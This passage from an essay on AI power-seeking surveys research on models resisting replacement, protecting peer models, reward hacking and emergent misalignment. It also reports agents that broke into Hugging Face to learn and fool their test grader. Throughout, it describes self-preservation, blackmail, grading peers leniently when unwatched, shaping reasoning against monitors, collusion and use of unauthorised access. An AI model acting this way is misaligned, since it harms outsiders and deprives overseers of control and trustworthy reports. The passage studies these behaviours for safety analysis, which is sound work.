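Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models without a storyline. They told a model that it was the AI system a company was using, gave it its own test scores and those of a possible replacement, and asked whether the company should keep it. In a separate conversation, they gave the same model the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. They repeated this for 1,000 scenarios, in which the replacement's average score was up to five percentage points higher.

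The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, but switching when it plays the new one. Recommending the old system in both roles doesn't count, because a small improvement may not justify switching. The table shows eight of the 23 models, with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

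| Model | Self-preservation rate | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 83.4% |

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores but very different rates. The bias was greatest when the replacement was only slightly better, which made excuses for staying easier to find. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the new system had done better on all four tests, then listed stability and integration costs as reasons to stay, though neither was in the prompt.

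But a model might argue for whichever system it is assigned to play, without caring about survival. Migliarini and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking models to judge the same scenarios from an outsider's perspective. The models' judgments as outsiders usually agreed with those they made as the replacement. For the most biased models, judgments made as the old system agreed with the outsider judgments no more often than chance, and sometimes less. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the old system resisting replacement. However, role-playing could still explain these results, because the replacement always had the better average score. A model arguing for the replacement would often be right anyway, and only a model arguing for the old system would need to stretch the facts.

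Telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement also lowered its self-preservation rate, from 76.6% to 32.1%. In a version of the model trained to reason at length before answering, the rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2%. Migliarini and colleagues interpret the remaining 32.1% as a sign that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. It could also mean that the simpler model has trouble reconciling an instruction with its assigned role, which would explain why the reasoning version does much better.

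A low self-preservation rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. In trials that used the models' real names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the Claude model had the stronger results. Gemini's choices look more like a bias towards its own product line than an attempt to avoid being switched off.

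### Models that protect other models

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported cases of models protecting other models, which they called *peer-preservation*. A wish to survive can't easily explain this behaviour. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes tests of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3. In each scenario, following an order would shut down another AI system. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

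Fortune (2026) reports that some models interfered with another model's shutdown or copied its weights to a different server. Some models assigned to grade another model graded it accurately when they appeared to believe people were watching, and inflated its scores when they didn't. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that peer-preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The models had an ordinary task and learned about the other model from documents they came across while doing it.

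Keeping the other model running doesn't seem to have helped with these tasks. Song's team suggests that the models were reproducing patterns of loyalty and self-preservation common in human writing. Whatever the cause, the behavior affects the inspection half of premise 3, because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker that protects the model it is checking would hide the faults it was meant to find.

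Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges the findings in three stages. Models first protect their own preferences from being changed in training. With more autonomy, they turn to blackmail and espionage when threatened with replacement, and finally they protect other models. The stages are useful for sorting the results by scope, but they don't show that one motive grows from each stage to the next, since the blackmail and the inflated grades may have quite different causes.

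### The newest models

Developers' reports on their latest models cover shutdown less than this research might suggest. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes no test labelled as measuring shutdown resistance or self-preservation. The closest tests examine whether the model accepts smaller restrictions. In one, a second model blocks an action as unsafe and tells the tested model not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model receives a warning, such as a denial of access. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI created both tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model to pass them.

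This is a real improvement, although Astra still ignored the point of a warning in almost one run in five, mostly when the stakes were low. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't say whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. As in the maths quiz, a clear instruction removed nearly all of the behaviour.

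Astra's good results are hard to interpret because its reasoning often refers to the possibility of a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such references in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had three days with the model and believes that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions aren't substantial evidence either way.

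Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". That is a comparison with earlier models, so how reassuring it is depends on how those models behaved.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that models resist shutdown so that they can finish their task, as Russell's coffee robot would. The maths quiz fits this explanation well, since Gemini resisted while it had problems left to solve and stopped once it had submitted its answers. The blackmail scenario fits less well, since most models still used blackmail when the replacement would have done the same job, and the peer-preservation results hardly fit.

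A model might also be obeying the more prominent of two instructions, the order to finish the quiz rather than the weaker-sounding one to allow shutdown. Defenders of premise 3 should prefer this explanation because, if it is right, the developer can solve the problem with a better prompt. The DeepMind results support it, and so does the fall from 60 attacks to 2 in the cybersecurity test. Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it resisted in 67% of runs even when the prompt gave shutdown priority over the task.

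Gemini's perfect compliance after finishing the quiz supports both explanations equally, because finishing removes both the reason to stay on and the instruction that conflicts with shutdown. To separate them, researchers could keep the wording of both instructions and tell the model that an identical copy will finish the quiz if it shuts down. A model that resists for the sake of the task would then have much less reason to resist, while one that is just following the order to keep solving problems would still resist.

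Role-play of a familiar story better explains the blackmail, and perhaps the loyalty to other models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that a model needs little training to learn such a role. Each training example was a single answer in which an AI system defends its continued operation. For instance, when asked whether it is alive, it says that it isn't in the biological sense, then explains that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then questioned the trained models in 36 scenarios, for up to eight turns each, and a judge scored their self-preservation from 1 to 10. Training on answers that gave the AI system a personal stake in its survival had the strongest effect.

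So a model can learn from text to plead for its life in situations it hasn't seen before, without any task that depends on its survival. One conversation that scored 8 contained open advocacy but no refusal or deception. Blackmail goes further than pleading, and this experiment doesn't show that imitation alone would produce it. Role-play could still do harm, because a model with access to a company's email could send someone a real threat if that is what its character would do.

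Models that suspect they are being tested could resist shutdown either less or more often. A model that suspects a safety test may behave well to pass it, while one that suspects a puzzle may try to beat the shutdown script, as Gemini's reasoning sometimes suggested. Migliarini and colleagues tested for the first effect by adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt. This barely changed how often the standard Qwen3-30B resisted shutdown, but it lowered the reasoning version's rate from 33.2% to 19.7%. That drop is weak evidence, because the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between repeated runs.

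They also altered two models' internal activity to suppress awareness of being tested. If the models had been hiding their bias from the testers, this should have raised their self-preservation rates, but neither rate rose. When the researchers instead made one of the models more suspicious, its rate fell from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suspicion can therefore make a model look safer, but it doesn't seem to have hidden much bias in these two. The researchers couldn't run this test on Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned a conflict of interest or something similar in 42.6% of its outputs.

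The explanations can all be partly true, and the main one probably differs between experiments. An unfinished task and unclear instructions explain most of the resistance in the quiz. Stories and assigned roles seem more important in the blackmail and replacement scenarios. None of the results establishes that a model has survival as a final goal, although the cases of blackmail without a goal conflict leave that possibility open. For each explanation, the table lists a result that would support it over the others if researchers changed one thing at a time in the same test.

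| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Means to the task | Resistance falls when an identical copy will finish the work |
| More prominent instruction | Resistance falls when the order to allow shutdown is as prominent as the task, even though shutdown would still leave the work unfinished |
| Familiar story | Resistance falls when a dull situation offers the same choices and consequences, or when the model's training text left out stories about machines that fight for survival |
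| Suspicion of a test | Resistance changes when researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested |

Reading a model's written reasoning would be quicker than running these tests, and much of the DeepMind reply relied on it, but this method may not work for much longer. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write much less.

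## How training can produce aims the developers did not choose

An agent with the final goal its developers wanted may still gain power while pursuing it. But developers can't write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They choose training data and a way of scoring the results, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. For premise 3 to hold, a system that scores well must nearly always have the aims its developers intended, or the developers must notice when it doesn't.

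A system can score well in training and still have an aim its developers did not intend. This can happen in at least four ways. The reward may measure the wrong thing. The system may learn a goal that fits the training cases but not new ones. Training may reward gaining power because power led to success. The system may also come to pursue for its own sake something that was at first only a means to another goal.

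### A reward that measures the wrong thing

*Rogue AIs*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it could have by following the course.

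This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It also happens outside games. *Rogue AIs* cites a 2019 study of software that chose patients for extra care, using their recent healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spent more on white patients than on black patients with the same needs, the software identified fewer than half as many black patients as it should have.

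Neither system sought power. A wrong reward leads to power-seeking only if access, resources or influence would raise the score and the system can get them. The boat had nothing to take over, but an agent that can write and run code may be able to reach the program that calculates its score. Controlling that program could be the easiest way to get a high score. So the same mistake in a reward can become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

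### A goal that fits only the training cases

Sometimes a system learns the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. When the researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Training can fail to distinguish between agents with different aims. Suppose a game level has two keys and ten chests, and each key opens one chest. An agent that cares only about chests will collect both keys and open two chests. An agent that also cares about keys will do the same, so the two earn equal rewards and training does not favour either. With ten keys and two chests, the first agent stops after collecting two keys, while the second goes after all ten.

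Developers can prevent this error by including levels with many keys in training. To prevent such errors in general, they have to guess which features occur together in the training cases but might not later. Thorstad gives another example, an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then deforested places with fewer trees.

The agent's attraction to keys is also evidence about how training selects goals, which the theorems about random goals left open. A huge number of goals would have fitted the training levels equally well, but the agent didn't learn one at random. It learned to value keys, which it regularly collected just before it earned a reward. If that is typical, we should worry less about the average of all possible goals and more about agents learning to value whatever usually comes before success. For an agent that does office work or writes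 software, that may well include passwords, permissions and computing time.

### Gaining power because it worked

Reinforcement learning usually judges an attempt by its result. In a simple version, after each attempt the training program changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, in proportion to

$$(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the attempt and $b$ is the average reward for similar attempts. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The factor $(R-b)$ is the same for every step, so training on a better-than-average attempt makes all of its actions more likely, including any that nobody wanted. Over many attempts, the effect on useless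 actions cancels out, because they turn up in failures as often as in successes. Actions that help earn reward become steadily more likely, whether they are clever work or theft.

OpenAI found an example when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. According to its technical report, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to the hidden library and look at the outputs. But it found a weakness that let it write files to where the library was stored, got direct access to the program and copied it into its answer. The answer earned a reward, so training reinforced what the agent had done.

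Models in these runs increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. Although nobody had asked for an agent that takes control of machines, this one discovered that its browser ran with administrator privileges, used them to give itself full control of the machine, and then changed the time.

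*Rogue AIs* describes an earlier, harmless case in which agents gained control they weren't rewarded for. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for evading the seekers, but they learned to gather the objects lying around and build shelters from them, because this kept them out of sight. Control over objects is power in the broad sense. Unlike the agent that broke into the library, though, the hiders weren't taking anything their designers meant to keep from them.

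OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It says some get through because developers often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish the ones to reward from the ones to punish, and because training runs are too large for it to make sure every task has a legitimate solution.

### A means that becomes an end

People first want money for what it can buy, but some come to want it for its own sake. *Rogue AIs* calls this change *intrinsification*, and cites experiments in which receiving money activated the reward system in adults' brains, as pleasant tastes and smells do. It suggests that an AI system could change in the same way. If some condition regularly accompanies success in training, the system might start to seek that condition even when it no longer leads to success.

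Of the four ways, this one could most directly give a system power as a final goal, which LeCun and Pinker say machines have no reason to want. There is little evidence for it. *Rogue AIs* calls its discussion of changing goals speculative and says these changes require agents that keep adapting after training. The closest example in a machine is probably the agent that kept collecting keys when they no longer helped it open chests.

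Researchers could test the hide-and-seek agents for intrinsification by removing the seekers and checking whether the hiders still gather boxes. If the hiders stop, the boxes were only a means. If they continue, it could just be habit, so the researchers would then have to block the usual way to the boxes. An agent that found a new way to reach them would be acting more like one that had gathering boxes as a goal in itself.

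### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

Worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that a model could pass without solving (summarised in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). As the models learned to cheat, they also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. Some pretended to share their developers' aims. The programming tasks hadn't rewarded any of these other behaviours.

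Training a model on something narrow can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but mostly doesn't go on to misbehave elsewhere. The idea is that cheating with permission doesn't teach the model to defy anyone.

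Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted in the system prompt at ways to cheat. For example, a program could stop before the tests ran, or recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

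The researchers then tested for misbehaviour in unrelated situations, and two of the tests directly involved power. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that its firm would expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager broke the rules. The model could frame someone for an invented violation. In the other, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misaligned models. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of these and eight other kinds of misbehaviour, clearly above models that hadn't. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as those that hadn't learned to cheat.

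Inoculation prompting may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also tried to replicate Anthropic's results, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. It also requires developers to control the training prompts and know what kind of cheating to expect.

Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. This appeared to work. The model spoke well of reward hacking when asked, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after the same reinforcement learning as before, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of the cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

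Documents could steer the model when they taught it something new. When Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions, models that later learned to cheat also adopted those positions. The documents failed when they had to replace the model's existing link between cheating and bad behaviour. This is a problem for the inspection half of premise 3, because a developer who questioned the model before the last stage of training would have concluded that the documents had worked.

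### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 involved a much more capable model, and nobody had designed it as an experiment on misalignment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent had to use one specified weakness and would fail if it used another.

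Two staff members of METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market but had its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

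Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data.

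METR's investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
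| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they warn that the AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes. Still, only a large error in the gap between 97 and 66 would change the overall conclusion.

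OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated. They attacked another company because they had mistakenly concluded from a paper that the grader would check.

The agents' motive was mostly reward hacking, with access as a means, but what they gained still makes this power-seeking because nobody meant them to have that access. METR's findings give little support to the idea that the agents wanted power for its own sake. One of the leading agents hoped the attack would lead to the software it had to break into, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. This is weak evidence because that agent's transcript ends soon afterwards.

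Other behaviour is harder to explain as agents trying to raise their own scores. Some agents knowingly ruined their chances of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about what would help with their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to what they called the "collective". An agent that behaves like this has departed somewhat from its assignment, but it might still value access only as a means to the group's success. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July. It did not study why agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters over the following six days.

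LeCun's comment that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do doesn't fit these findings well. Their instructions restricted them to one weakness in one program. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was part of the assignment.

It is less clear how the agents came to behave this way, and METR did not investigate. OpenAI reports from its training records that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI says may have made the model more inclined to cheat in the test. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, the attack reflected both a reward for unauthorised access and a habit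 of teamwork that suited some training tasks but not this one.

### Does it help that models understand what people mean?

Thorstad accepts that developers will sometimes reward the wrong thing or produce a system with a goal they didn't intend. He denies that this gives us reason to expect a catastrophe, which he says would require an extraordinary degree of misalignment. The system might care far too little about whether humans lose control, or care so much about something else that this outweighed the loss. A slight misalignment, such as overvaluing green tea a little, would not be enough.

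Thorstad's main reason for optimism is that language models can understand instructions in a way the boat-racing agent could not. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. A machine given only the literal goal could naturally make that mistake. According to Thorstad, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he asked about infecting everyone, it refused on the grounds that the point of curing cancer is to save lives and prevent suffering.

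He makes a similar argument about goals that generalise badly. A simple agent trained on only a few kinds of level may learn to pursue keys for their own sake. A model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why that would be a mistake, and as developers train systems in more varied situations, fewer situations are new to them. He says that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require, and that many depend on very simple systems.

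As Thorstad says, we no longer have to spell out every human value in a formula, but a model can know what people want without acting on it. The agents in July often had this knowledge. One wrote in its reasoning that its user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Asking GPT-4o about an imaginary cancer cure tests what it knows, which is little evidence of what a model will do after days of failing at a task, when a forbidden shortcut is available.

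Understanding what people mean can even make reward hacking easier, because the same ability presumably helps a model work out what they check. The boat found its three targets by trial and error, whereas the agents in the ExploitGym test read a research paper, inferred what a grader would look for and planned how to fake it.

Still, some agents' moral understanding affected what they did. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, and another vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided not to, and at least one refused to join the attack. Thorstad would expect scruples like these to keep an agent from doing worse things. But METR found that ethical concerns seldom limited the agents' actions, and although a handful of agents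 considered alerting a human, it found none that tried. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

So the incident does not refute Thorstad's claim about catastrophe. Breaking into a company to cheat on a test is far from disempowering humanity, and one can't extrapolate from the first to the second just by imagining more of the same. But the attack did not depend on the system being simple. It is also a problem for premise 3 even without a catastrophe, because a leading developer had trained an agent that would take other people's credentials to score well with a grader.

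### How much developers catch before release

A defender of premise 3 can still point out that OpenAI never released the research model. The company shut it down, locked away its weights and reported what had gone wrong. It also says the test was unusually likely to bring out this behaviour because it had impossible tasks, very long runs and reduced safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT's customers get, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell, possibly by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, which uses models to check agents' actions, on some of the attackers' runs and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

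OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for. If they are right, customers were much safer than Hugging Face was. But this is a weak defence of premise 3, which depends on the assumption that a system can do no harm until somebody releases it. An agent that can break out of a test can harm outsiders while its developers are still inspecting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests.

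The inspection was also slow. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. In its report, quoted by Axios, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

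A later case gives the sceptics more support. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI found an unwanted tendency and kept the product off the market at a real cost to itself, which fits the claim in premise 3 that developers will do so. But the tests also count against the other half of the premise, because OpenAI had still produced a model that overstepped its limits two months after the Hugging Face attack, when it had strong reason to train the behaviour away.

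Developers may also get better at fixing faults. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports success on all ten of the failures it targeted. If AI systems can do this work cheaply, developers could fix far more faults than human researchers have time for. But developers can only target faults that someone has noticed, and even complete success on those wouldn't show how many remain undetected.

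Attempts to fix a model can also hide a fault instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment in place, so that a model behaves well until a contextual trigger in its input brings the problem back. A developer who tests the model without that trigger will not see the problem. To measure how much testing misses, one team could plant faults of this kind in a model, each with a trigger that only that team knows, and a second team could look for them using its usual pre-release tests.

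## Power lost as a side effect of competition

Premise 4 is that if no single actor cedes power, power is not ceded. The same reasoning fails for fishing. Hardly any crew wants to deplete the fish, yet fleets have ruined many fishing grounds, because each crew keeps its whole catch and shares the damage with everyone else.

Economists use the term *externality* for harm that a decision does to people other than the one who makes it. Delegating work to AI can create one. A bank that lets software approve loans without a human check keeps all the savings in time and salaries. If the software turns out to be unsafe, or leaves nobody able to explain who gets credit and why, customers and other banks suffer part of the harm. The bank may therefore delegate more than it would if all the harm fell on it.

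### Two firms that would both rather keep control

Suppose two competing firms each decide whether a human must approve their AI agents' actions. The table gives one firm's earnings first and its rival's second.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 1 more by delegating. The rival is in the same position, so both make the sound choice to delegate and earn 2 each, although they would have preferred to both keep approval and earn 3 each.

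These numbers could arise if a firm that delegates takes 1.5 from a rival that doesn't, and also creates a risk that lowers each firm's earnings by 0.5. A firm that delegates alone then earns 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4. If both delegate, neither takes anything from the other, but each bears the risk from both decisions and earns 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.

Charging firms more than 1 for each delegation reverses their incentive to delegate. With a charge of 1.2, delegating earns 2.8 instead of 4, or 0.8 instead of 2, so each firm does better by keeping approval whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore keep approval and avoid the charge.

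Firms that compete for years may not need a charge. Suppose each firm keeps approval until the other delegates, and delegates from then on. Delegating first gains a firm 1 once and costs it 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, keeping approval is at least as good when

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

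But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and no single round decides the contest. Outsiders can't easily see how an AI company uses its own models, and a company might hope that the first firm whose AI builds much better AI will stay ahead for good.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Firms also choose which system to delegate to, and other firms copy the choices that prove profitable. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this amounts to natural selection, which requires only that members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies adapt models to different jobs, developers reuse the designs and data of old models in new ones, and buyers adopt some models more than others. Hendrycks compares this to the history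 of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and its successor, Microsoft Edge, is built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

His contentious claim is that selection will favour *selfish* systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule may seldom break the law, but it has more options, so it does better whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. Once agents have gone months without a mistake, companies stop checking their work and give them bank accounts and the authority to hire and fire. Agents that gain influence, or persuade people not to switch them off, do better still. Rivals copy the most successful agents, so power-seeking spreads even though no company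 asked for it.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies keep the trait unchanged, it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is how much of the trait an agent has, such as a willingness to use access nobody gave it, and $w$ is the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average, and the covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose 1% of agents have the trait and each leaves 10% more copies than an agent without it. Agents with the trait become the majority after 49 generations. That would take decades if a generation is a yearly product release, but much less than a day if, as Hendrycks imagines, AI systems modify themselves hundreds of times an hour.

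But the covariance in the equation could be positive or negative. People still decide which systems to copy, just as farmers have bred docile cattle for thousands of years. If buyers drop agents that exceed their authority, the trait becomes rarer. Hendrycks's best answer is that an agent that only appears useful may also sell well. If buyers can punish only the violations they notice, selection would leave the agents that hide theirs. He also expects careless developers to undercut careful ones. The artificial conscience lowered scores in the MACHIAVELLI games by 7%. A firm with no close rivals could easily tolerate a loss like that, but a firm in a tight race might not be able to.

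Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the term to systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. A system could do either while following its owner's instructions exactly, so it is easier to show that systems that are selfish in this broad sense will spread than to show that systems will seek power their owners didn't mean them to have.

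### Losing power to obedient machines

Humanity could lose power even if every machine does what its owner wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of their economies, cultures and governments "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions such as governments and companies now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions need people's labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies serve people because people have money, which they get mainly by doing work that somebody needs.

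If AI does most work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind its competitors. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the shift to AI. Wages stop supporting consumer demand. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, content or represented.

Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

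These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money to influence law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while most economic activity serves purposes they didn't choose. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

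This argument is about more than whether anyone will build power-seeking AI. If it is right, premise 4 is false, but the conclusion of the argument from intentions could still be true, since every machine involved might be perfectly obedient. In that case, testing models before release wouldn't reveal anything wrong with them. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classes this kind of risk as unintentional, much of the remedy will probably be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are still met.

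The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will neglect people who are less needed. Governments pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those governments still depend on everyone else's work, as every known state has. Oil states are a rough precedent. Many governments that rely on oil revenue are repressive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

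*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this and similar scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress can pause, people have more time to notice what is happening and respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because the companies and governments that would have to respond are under the same pressures. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

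### Competition among AI companies in 2026

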